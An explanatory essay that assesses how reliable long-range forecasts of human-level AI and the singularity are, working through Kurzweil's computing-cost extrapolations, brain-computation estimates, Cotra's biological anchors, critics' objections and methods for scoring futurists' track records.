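# How reliable are long-range forecasts of progress toward and beyond human-level AI?

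## What these forecasts claim and what would make them reliable

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works at Google, forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level by 2029 and that a "singularity" will come around 2045. His dates are the best known in a line of forecasts that goes back to the 1950s. Computer scientists, mathematicians and, more recently, survey researchers and forecasting groups have tried to predict when machines will match the human mind and what will happen afterwards. Most of these forecasts are long-range, with a horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) of ten years or more.

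In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects an AI to pass a strict Turing test in 2029, a date he has given since 1999. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and cannot tell which is which. By 2045 he expects people to have merged with AI, through links between the brain and computers in the cloud that extend the mind many millions of times over. A panel of judges could settle the 2029 claim in about a week, but it is much harder to say what would settle the 2045 claim, which also depends on nanotechnology and brain science.

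He has kept both dates. On the radio programme Science Friday, he stuck with 2045 and said the Turing test milestone would probably come before 2029. He repeated the 2045 forecast in a lecture that MIT News covered in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

### What the terms mean

Human-level AI can do almost every mental task that a capable person can. Forecasters' exact definitions differ. Kurzweil mostly uses the Turing test, but in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* he distinguishes "human-level intelligence", which matches the most skilled people in a particular area, from artificial general intelligence. He predicts both for 2029.

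Any such line is hard to draw because machines do not improve evenly. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) pointed out that, whatever set of jobs a forecaster picks as the threshold, a machine will probably be vastly better than people at many of them by the time it matches people at the last. Kurzweil similarly notes that, in his own test, a machine that instantly solved any mathematics problem would reveal that it was not human, so it could pass only by hiding some of its ability. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same progress and still publish dates years apart, if one is dating the moment AI overtakes people at most mental work and the other is dating the moment it matches them at all of it.

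Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described nearly the same thing, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine", and gave a reason to expect it soon after human-level AI. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

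Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of technological change so fast that ordinary expectations fail. The word comes from mathematics and physics, but he stresses that he means it as a metaphor and does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to spread the term, used it differently. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defines it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route. If superintelligent machines existed in 2045 but nobody had a computer linked to their brain, Vinge's singularity would have happened but not Kurzweil's.

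Most of the dates are based on Moore's law. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase in ten years and a 1,024-fold increase in twenty. Moore's law is a trend in what one industry achieved with transistors, not a physical law or a measure of intelligence. Kurzweil treats it as one case of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reaches his dates by extending that pattern.

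### Earlier dates

Four forecasts from before Kurzweil's come up again and again.

- Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave machines twenty years. Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, wrote that by then they would be capable of any work a man can do, which sets a deadline of 1985.
- I. J. Good, also in 1965, thought it ["more probable than not"]that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century.
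- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, opened his 1988 book *Mind Children* with the belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time. That means 2038. The same book had a separate date for hardware. As Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by about 2020 or 2030.
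- Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He then made the claim more exact: he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Simon's and Good's deadlines passed without the machines they predicted. However, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, went back to the original texts and doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind (*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, 2016). He dates Simon's sentence to 1960 and notes that Simon went on to predict which jobs people would keep: rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that need a human face. The doubt is fair, but these predictions don't settle the matter, because Simon was arguing from comparative advantage. That depends on relative productivity, so people can keep a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do.

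A common complaint about these forecasts is that the predicted date keeps receding. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Good's forecasts fit this pattern. In 1959 he guessed about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Kurzweil may be wrong, but he has kept the date he gave for human-level AI in 1999, which was thirty years away then and is three years away now.

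### Four things a forecast can get right

A forecaster can be right or wrong about whether an event happens, when it happens, where it falls in a sequence of events, and what its consequences are. People often count success on one of these as success on all of them.

A forecast can be right about whether something will happen and wrong about when. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon was right that a machine could do it, but his forecast was useless to anyone who had to plan for 1967. Experts also predict dates that are too late. According to Kurzweil, Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away. Google showed one the next month.

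Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen, and said that hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. He expected this if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical objections to machine thought were sound. Few forecasters name an early sign like this, but it helps a great deal because other people can check it long before the final date.

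Claims about the order of developments can also be checked early in this way, and the order can be right even if every development comes later than predicted. Kurzweil reasoned that for an AI to pass a valid Turing test by 2029, AI would need a great variety of intellectual achievements by 2020. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers would very likely be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI from scratch.

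The forecasters disagree most about consequences. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machine intelligence to bring great changes in the first half of this century, and their dates are close. Vinge concluded that the human era would end shortly afterwards and listed physical extinction among the possibilities. Kurzweil expects life to become profoundly better by 2045 if people handle the dangers well. If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, that will support Kurzweil's timing but won't help decide between their views of the consequences.

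### Accuracy, calibration and skill

A forecast can be scored only if people can tell whether it came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, sorted old forecasts by how easily this can be done. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder to check, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else.

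A forecast about human-level AI needs detailed rules to be checkable. In 2002 Kurzweil bet on his 2029 date against Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges chats by text for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. The rules still leave some discretion, because a three-person committee picks the judges and some judges are easier to fool than others.

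Once outcomes are clear, forecasts can be judged on accuracy, calibration and skill. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance should occur. Skill is how much better the forecaster did than a simple baseline rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

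The most common measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

$N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

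Suppose a forecaster says 90% every time and is right 45% of the time. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time gets 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens, which is a better score because lower is better.

The forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of their score to the baseline's, or 1 − 0.45/0.25 = −0.8. A skill of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from poor calibration. If the same person had said 45% every time, the score would have been 0.2475. But those forecasts would still be almost useless, because they would give the same probability to events that happened and events that did not.

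How good a forecasting record looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build a good record with forecasts like "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion", and that anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips. He suggests comparing forecasters with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a straight-line extension of the past trend. For most old long-range forecasts, nobody recorded such a comparison.

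Most of these forecasts also lack probabilities, so calculating a Brier score requires guessing them. Good's "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 90%. The machine he predicted did not appear by 2000, so a 51% forecast would score 0.26, about the same as a 50% forecast, while a 90% forecast would score a much worse 0.81.

### Why a long horizon makes testing hard

One could test whether people can forecast decades ahead by collecting many precise forecasts, waiting, and scoring them, but Muehlhauser objects that each such study takes at least ten years to give a result. A forecast of human-level AI is even harder to evaluate, because it yields a single outcome. If a machine passes Kurzweil's test in time, someone who gave it a 90% chance will score 0.01 and someone who gave it 60% will score 0.16, but one event cannot show which probability was sensible.

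A forecaster's other predictions provide more outcomes to check, but often fewer independent ones than their number suggests, because the outcomes are correlated. Kurzweil writes that the falling price of computing will enable, directly or indirectly, "almost all the coming breakthroughs" in his book. Many of his predictions should therefore come true or fail together, depending on whether that trend continues. A standard statistical correction counts $n$ outcomes with an average correlation of $\rho$ as about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Twenty predictions with an average correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or roughly two.

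Many forecasts also come from the same few sources. Muehlhauser looked at 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from just three: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Agreement among people who read and write to one another is weak evidence that they are right.

The passage of time also makes long-range forecasts hard to score. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. Other forecasters revise their forecasts, as Good did, so a critic can pick the worst version and an admirer the best. It is fairer to score every version from the day it was given. The statistics used to check a forecast can change too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000,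 but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which started counting at 15.

Forecasters have little reason to be careful if nobody will check their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor the funders behind even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to score them. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is a rare exception. Under its rules, if either man is unavailable in 2029, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will appoint someone to represent his views.

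With so little direct evidence, it makes sense to test a forecast in stages, starting with what is easiest to check. The first stage is to examine how the forecaster got the date, since a date that shifts by decades when one input changes is doubtful whatever the forecaster's reputation. The second is to check the track records of the forecaster and of other people who forecast over similar horizons. The third is to test the underlying trend separately by hindcasting, which means applying the method to data up to some past year and comparing the result with what followed. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and detailed scenarios can then be compared with events as they unfold. Forecasts of what follows human-level AI come last, because they are subject to every weakness of the earlier steps and also depend on whether trends from a world of human researchers still apply once AI does the research.

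## How a date for human-level AI is derived from computing trends

Kurzweil plots how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money has bought in each year and extends the curve. He then estimates how many calculations per second the human brain performs and finds the year in which the curve reaches that number. He argues separately that the software will be ready by then. He gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and published new versions of the figures in 2001, 2005 and 2024.

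### The cost curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought. On a chart whose vertical axis goes up in powers of ten, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upward. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate was itself growing. He calls this "double" exponential growth and fits it with a formula:

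$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(y-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

Here *S* is calculations per second per $1,000 and *y* is the year. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so *S* is about 2.5 billion. The doubling time of *S* shrinks from about four years in 1900 to fourteen or fifteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

Kurzweil explains the curve with a small model, which he tidied up in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. *W* therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computing, *N*, and assumes that it also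 grows exponentially. With that addition, *W* grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*, which makes its growth double exponential.

Almost everything depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. A more general version of the model is:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W^{a}$$

If *a* is 1, growth is exponential. If *a* is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil works through that case and rejects it because matter and energy are finite. If *a* is below 1, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth is slower than any exponential. With *a* = ½, for example, knowledge eventually grows only with the square of time. Kurzweil thinks his assumption is conservative, since separate innovations multiply one another's effects, but he has no measurement of how much harder innovations become to find.

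Kurzweil's 2001 formula has overestimated the growth in computing per dollar since 2005. It gives a 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* he says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. The shortfall is a factor of about twenty, or nearly six years of progress at that pace. The same book also gives a 2.8-billion-fold increase between 1969 and 2016, which is one doubling every eighteen months. Computing has therefore become cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate for half a century, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking as he expected. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

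Kurzweil applies his law not only to computer prices but to any evolutionary process, biological or technological, and he says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. He seems to count each decade at the rate it ends with; a continuous count gives about 15,000. Nobody has defined a "year of progress" well enough to check this. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reasonably objects that he chooses his examples selectively and that many technologies have not followed the law. The date for human-level AI depends only on the computing trend, not on this broader law.

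### How much computing a brain does

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹.

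In his 1998 paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec instead started from the retina. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An advantage of this method is that engineers had built machine vision programs to compare with the retina, but the method assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per gram as the retina does.

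These estimates range over a factor of 100,000. They also count somewhat different things, since an instruction on an ordinary processor differs from a calculation in a neural connection. Kurzweil assumed that hardware specialised for neural networks would make neural-connection calculations at least 100 times cheaper. He built that saving into his projections from 2000 onwards and estimated that it was equivalent to about six years of progress in computing.

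### The crossing date

With a constant doubling time, finding the date takes one line:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{brain estimate}}{\text{present computation}}\right)$$

Take 2000 as the start, with 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000, and use Kurzweil's 2001 brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶. The ratio is 8 million, which is about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year the curve reaches the brain in 2023, the date Kurzweil gives. Other inputs give other dates:

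| Brain estimate (per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2015 | 2020 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2022 | 2029 | 2044 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2023 | 2031 | 2046 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 2032 | 2043 | 2064 |

Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date relatively little. In *Information Technology Symposium* (Rothstein, Kurzweil and Weisberg, 2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his date by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six. His logic is right, because each tenfold error adds only a little over three doublings. But the delays he gives are too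 short, because they assume a doubling every ten or eleven months. At sixteen months per doubling, a thousandfold error, which is ten doublings, adds about 13 years, and a billionfold error adds 40.

An error in the doubling time moves the date more than an error in the brain estimate does, because it applies to every doubling. If computing per dollar doubles every two years instead of every year, the 2023 date moves to 2046. With yearly doublings, the brain estimate would have to be off by a factor of eight million to move the date that far.

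The choice of $1,000 is arbitrary, but it also affects the date. With a budget of $1 million, the crossing comes ten doublings earlier. Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2023, $1,000 still did not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The highest value on the graph in Kurzweil's 2024 book is 10¹² calculations per second per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000.

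Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI allowed six to ten years for software after a $1,000 computer matched the brain. In 1999 he expected that match in about 2019. In 2001 he gave 2023 in one passage and around 2020 in another, and his 2005 publications also give both years. On the sixteen-month trend, with his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing capacity, a $1,000 computer matches the brain only in 2029, which leaves no time for software. If human-level AI still arrives by 2029, it will be because developers spend far more than $1,000 on the computers they use.

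### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil accepts that enough hardware does not by itself produce intelligence. The route he found most compelling was to copy the brain by scanning it, modelling its regions and using what researchers learned to design AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. On this account, the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data both double every year, and models follow soon after the data, so understanding of the brain should also grow exponentially. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s.

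AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never compares progress in understanding the brain with the hardware trend in terms of years. Calculating a crossing date takes a present level and a target. Kurzweil has both for hardware, but nobody knows how much understanding of the brain human-level AI requires, or how much that understanding improves when scan data doubles. The software half of his forecast is therefore a guess that exponential growth will be fast enough.

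Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this half in a 2011 article in MIT's *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake", meaning that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). In terms of Kurzweil's model, they thought *a* was below 1 for brain science. They also thought AI research was improving too slowly and irregularly for anyone to rely on building the software from scratch.

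In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen mainly by arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that gives rise to it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He had made this argument before, and the blog post *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) has a good reply. A genome starts a process of development that keeps adding information, so its size doesn't limit how complex the result can be. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't measure how much information it takes to write all the operating systems and games that run on it.

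Both sides were arguing mostly about neuroscience, but AI developers made progress without first understanding the brain. The writer Lincoln Cannon anticipated this possibility in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), which objected that people can build a working model of something they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but the same is true of training a neural network. Nobody has effective models of the whole human brain in 2026, so Kurzweil's preferred route failed on his own schedule. Meanwhile, AI systems write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This badly weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that AI built from scratch would improve slowly. The complexity brake may still be real in brain science, where progress in AI hardly tests it.

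In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also expected people to train large neural networks to understand language and then let them read "all of the world's literature", which is closer to what eventually worked. A story in his 2024 book helps explain why this took so long. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell, whose Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers should solve the problem, but had not tried it. Networks with many layers became widely successful only in the 2010s, once researchers had enough computing power and training examples. Cheap computing can thus make an old idea work, which is a much better reason to expect software to follow hardware than the one about brain scans.

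John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, agreed in Sawyer and McCarthy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2002) that human-level AI would come, but he objected to putting a date on it because he thought it needed fundamental conceptual advances. "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years", he wrote, although he doubted that it would take that long. The progress of 2025 and 2026 makes the far end of that range look very unlikely, since existing methods keep producing new abilities. But a missing idea could still delay the last few abilities that separate AI from people, and a graph of computing prices would not reveal it.

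Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made a more general objection in *Kurzweil's Argument for the Success of AI* (2006), which was that Kurzweil had not proved that AI would succeed at all. McDermott was right, although Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, defended much of Kurzweil's case the following year. Proof is a lot to ask of any forecast, and the objection is weaker now that AI does so much intellectual work, but it is still a reason to treat a crossing date as conditional. The date is an estimate of when the hardware will be cheap if the trend holds, and it doesn't include the probability that the software will work by then.

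### Estimating the cost of training

The brain estimate covers the computing needed to run a finished mind, but modern AI systems need far more to learn than to run. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computation it would take to train one instead. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. This overlaps with human-level AI but is not identical to it.

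Each "anchor" is an estimate of the training requirement based on something in biology. The lowest is based on a human lifetime. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person reaches adult ability in about a billion seconds (32 years), learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The highest is based on evolution. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that led to humans performed about 10⁴¹ operations. For the anchors in between, she considered a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain and estimated its training requirement by extrapolating from smaller networks. Training takes far more computation if the network must act for months before getting feedback than if it gets feedback on every word.

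She then let three things improve together: the price of hardware, the efficiency of training methods, and the amount that developers are willing to spend. Their growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{price}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{methods}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{spending}}}$$

Cotra assumed that computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would each double roughly every two and a half years, and spending roughly every two. Together, these trends double the effective computing used to train the largest AI systems about every nine months, until the size of the economy limits spending. Kurzweil's curve covers only computing per dollar. Anyone who extends that trend and ignores the other two will greatly underestimate how fast the largest AI systems grow.

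The anchors are so far apart that they cannot narrow the date much on their own. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes 56 doublings, or more than 40 years even at nine months each. Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each anchor, and her weights gave a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her reasons included continued progress and a lower bar, since AI that could automate AI research might be transformative on its own. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of about thirteen years, or about 2036, for a different milestone, AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs.

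Events since then favour the lower part of her range, but not the very bottom. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twenty times the human-lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not human-level AI. But the systems of 2026 do a great deal of expert work, and their training runs are still many orders of magnitude below the middle of the range, which is around 10³² operations. If human-level AI comes soon, most of the anchors will have been much too high.

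Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A better method can enormously reduce the computation AI requires, and nobody can predict from the brain when that method will be invented. He made the same objection to Moravec's forecasts. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which matched an old joke that strong AI is always forecast to be thirty years away.

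Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were better for setting bounds on the date than for picking one. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it backs away from the median that most readers remembered. Developments since 2021 have favoured Yudkowsky's view of how much computation is needed, because training methods have achieved a lot with relatively little. Still, Cotra was right to follow training computation rather than the price of a desktop computer, because training larger systems did produce new abilities.

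### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's later date uses the same price curve and more assumptions. AI Impacts sets out the arithmetic from his 2005 book, which projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and that the world will by then spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together is also 10²⁶, from 10 billion people at 10¹⁶ each. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he calls the human total "basically, for all practical purposes, fixed".

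Kurzweil places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new computers would then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today, which he judges enough for a profound break. He does not choose the early 2030s, when he expects new machines to first match the computing power of humanity.

AI Impacts could not see why Kurzweil set the threshold at machines a billion times as powerful as all of humanity. If machines equal to humanity do not transform the world in the early 2030s, it is unclear why machines a billion times more powerful would. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, each factor of a thousand in the threshold moves the date by about 13 years. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares humanity with the computers produced in one year, when he should count all the computers in operation, but this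 is a minor problem if computers last only a few years.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. At the sixteen-month pace that Kurzweil reports in 2024, it takes 40 years and ends in about 2072. The top of his range for the early 2030s is 10²⁹ for a year's new computers, and growth from there at the same pace reaches his threshold in about 2059. Even in his 2005 appendix, $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ until about 2049. The 2029 date could still hold under ordinary exponential growth, but 2045, as he calculated it, requires double-exponential growth, which has not appeared.

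Kurzweil also expects an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, which might produce a singularity well before or long after 2045. His calculation of the 2045 date has no separate term for such an explosion.

### Limits to the trend

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The two shapes are very hard to tell apart early on. When an ordinary S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only about 1% below the exponential it started on. Data from that stage can fit an exponential closely without indicating where growth will stop.

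Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that every technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one runs out. He counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next. So far computing has kept getting cheaper, as he predicted, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon in the chips AI developers use. The four past transitions are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but they don't guarantee that it will come before integrated circuits stop improving.

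Modis's objection matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 date than for his date for human-level AI. Computing only has to reach about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 to support his case for human-level AI, and it is now within a few doublings of that. The 2045 calculation needs ten billion times more, so a ceiling anywhere in between would invalidate that date without affecting the earlier one.

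Quiggin's objection is economic. He first made it in a group blog post, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), where he dismissed most of Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology but took Moore's law seriously. When computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, he wrote, people may do much the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing shrinks as a share of the economy and other industries carry on as usual. Or they may use computers for more and more of what the economy produces, and growth speeds up towards the pace of the computer industry. He pointed to communications, where technical progress in everything that could go digital jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% in about 1990.

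Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is constant, total spending changes with price *P* as follows:

$$\text{spending} \propto P^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If the price of computing falls a thousandfold, total spending on it roughly quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2 and falls to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Growth continues as before only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought it was slightly above 1. He also warned that in some fields, such as weather forecasting, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady improvement.

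Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 and again the next month. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he added that superintelligent agents, if they are built, would let AI take over the economy. The alternative is that AI transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unaffected. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" for now but says no one can be sure. Recent progress in AI has not settled whether spending on computing will keep growing, because a machine can be brilliant at mathematics without people wanting to spend ever more on computing. Kurzweil gets his double exponential by assuming that this spending keeps growing exponentially, so if falling prices stop drawing in more money, the extra acceleration in his model stops too.

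## How to score a futurist: the case of Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's deadline for human-level AI is three years away, but the dates he set for many of his other predictions have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book that gave the 2029 date, also describes life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail. People who have graded his predictions put his accuracy between 7% and 94%. They mostly agree about what the world was like in those years but disagree about what counts as a prediction and what counts as a correct one.

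The most careful grading so far is by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had volunteers mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 (*Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, 2013) and for 2019 (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020). His method needs only a few additions to work for any futurist.

### A scoring procedure

1. Collect every prediction the person made for the period. Critics pick out misses and admirers pick out hits. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong, Kurzweil fairly replied that he had made 108. But whoever compiles the full list also has choices to make. The science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), could not tell whether the 108 included self-piloting cars and sharp reductions in cancer, which Kurzweil had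 also expected by 2009.
2. Split compound predictions into single claims. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. As one prediction this is a failure. As two it scores 50%, although the second claim took little foresight.
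3. Fix the date, the place and the tolerance before grading. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), Armstrong told his volunteers to give Kurzweil until 2011 and to consider only the United States unless he had specified somewhere else.
4. Have several people grade each claim independently. Armstrong gave every volunteer the statements in a different random order and asked for a mark from 1 (true) to 5 (false). A reader proposed also testing reversed statements, such as "this technology will not be common", on separate raters. If the share who accept a statement and the share who accept its reverse add up to more than 100%, the raters are too generous.
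5. Let graders answer "cannot decide", and publish how often they do. Vague wording should not earn the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.
6. Rate how hard each claim was, ideally by looking at what other people were predicting at the time.
7. Compare the total with a baseline, such as what informed people expected or what would have happened if existing trends had simply continued.

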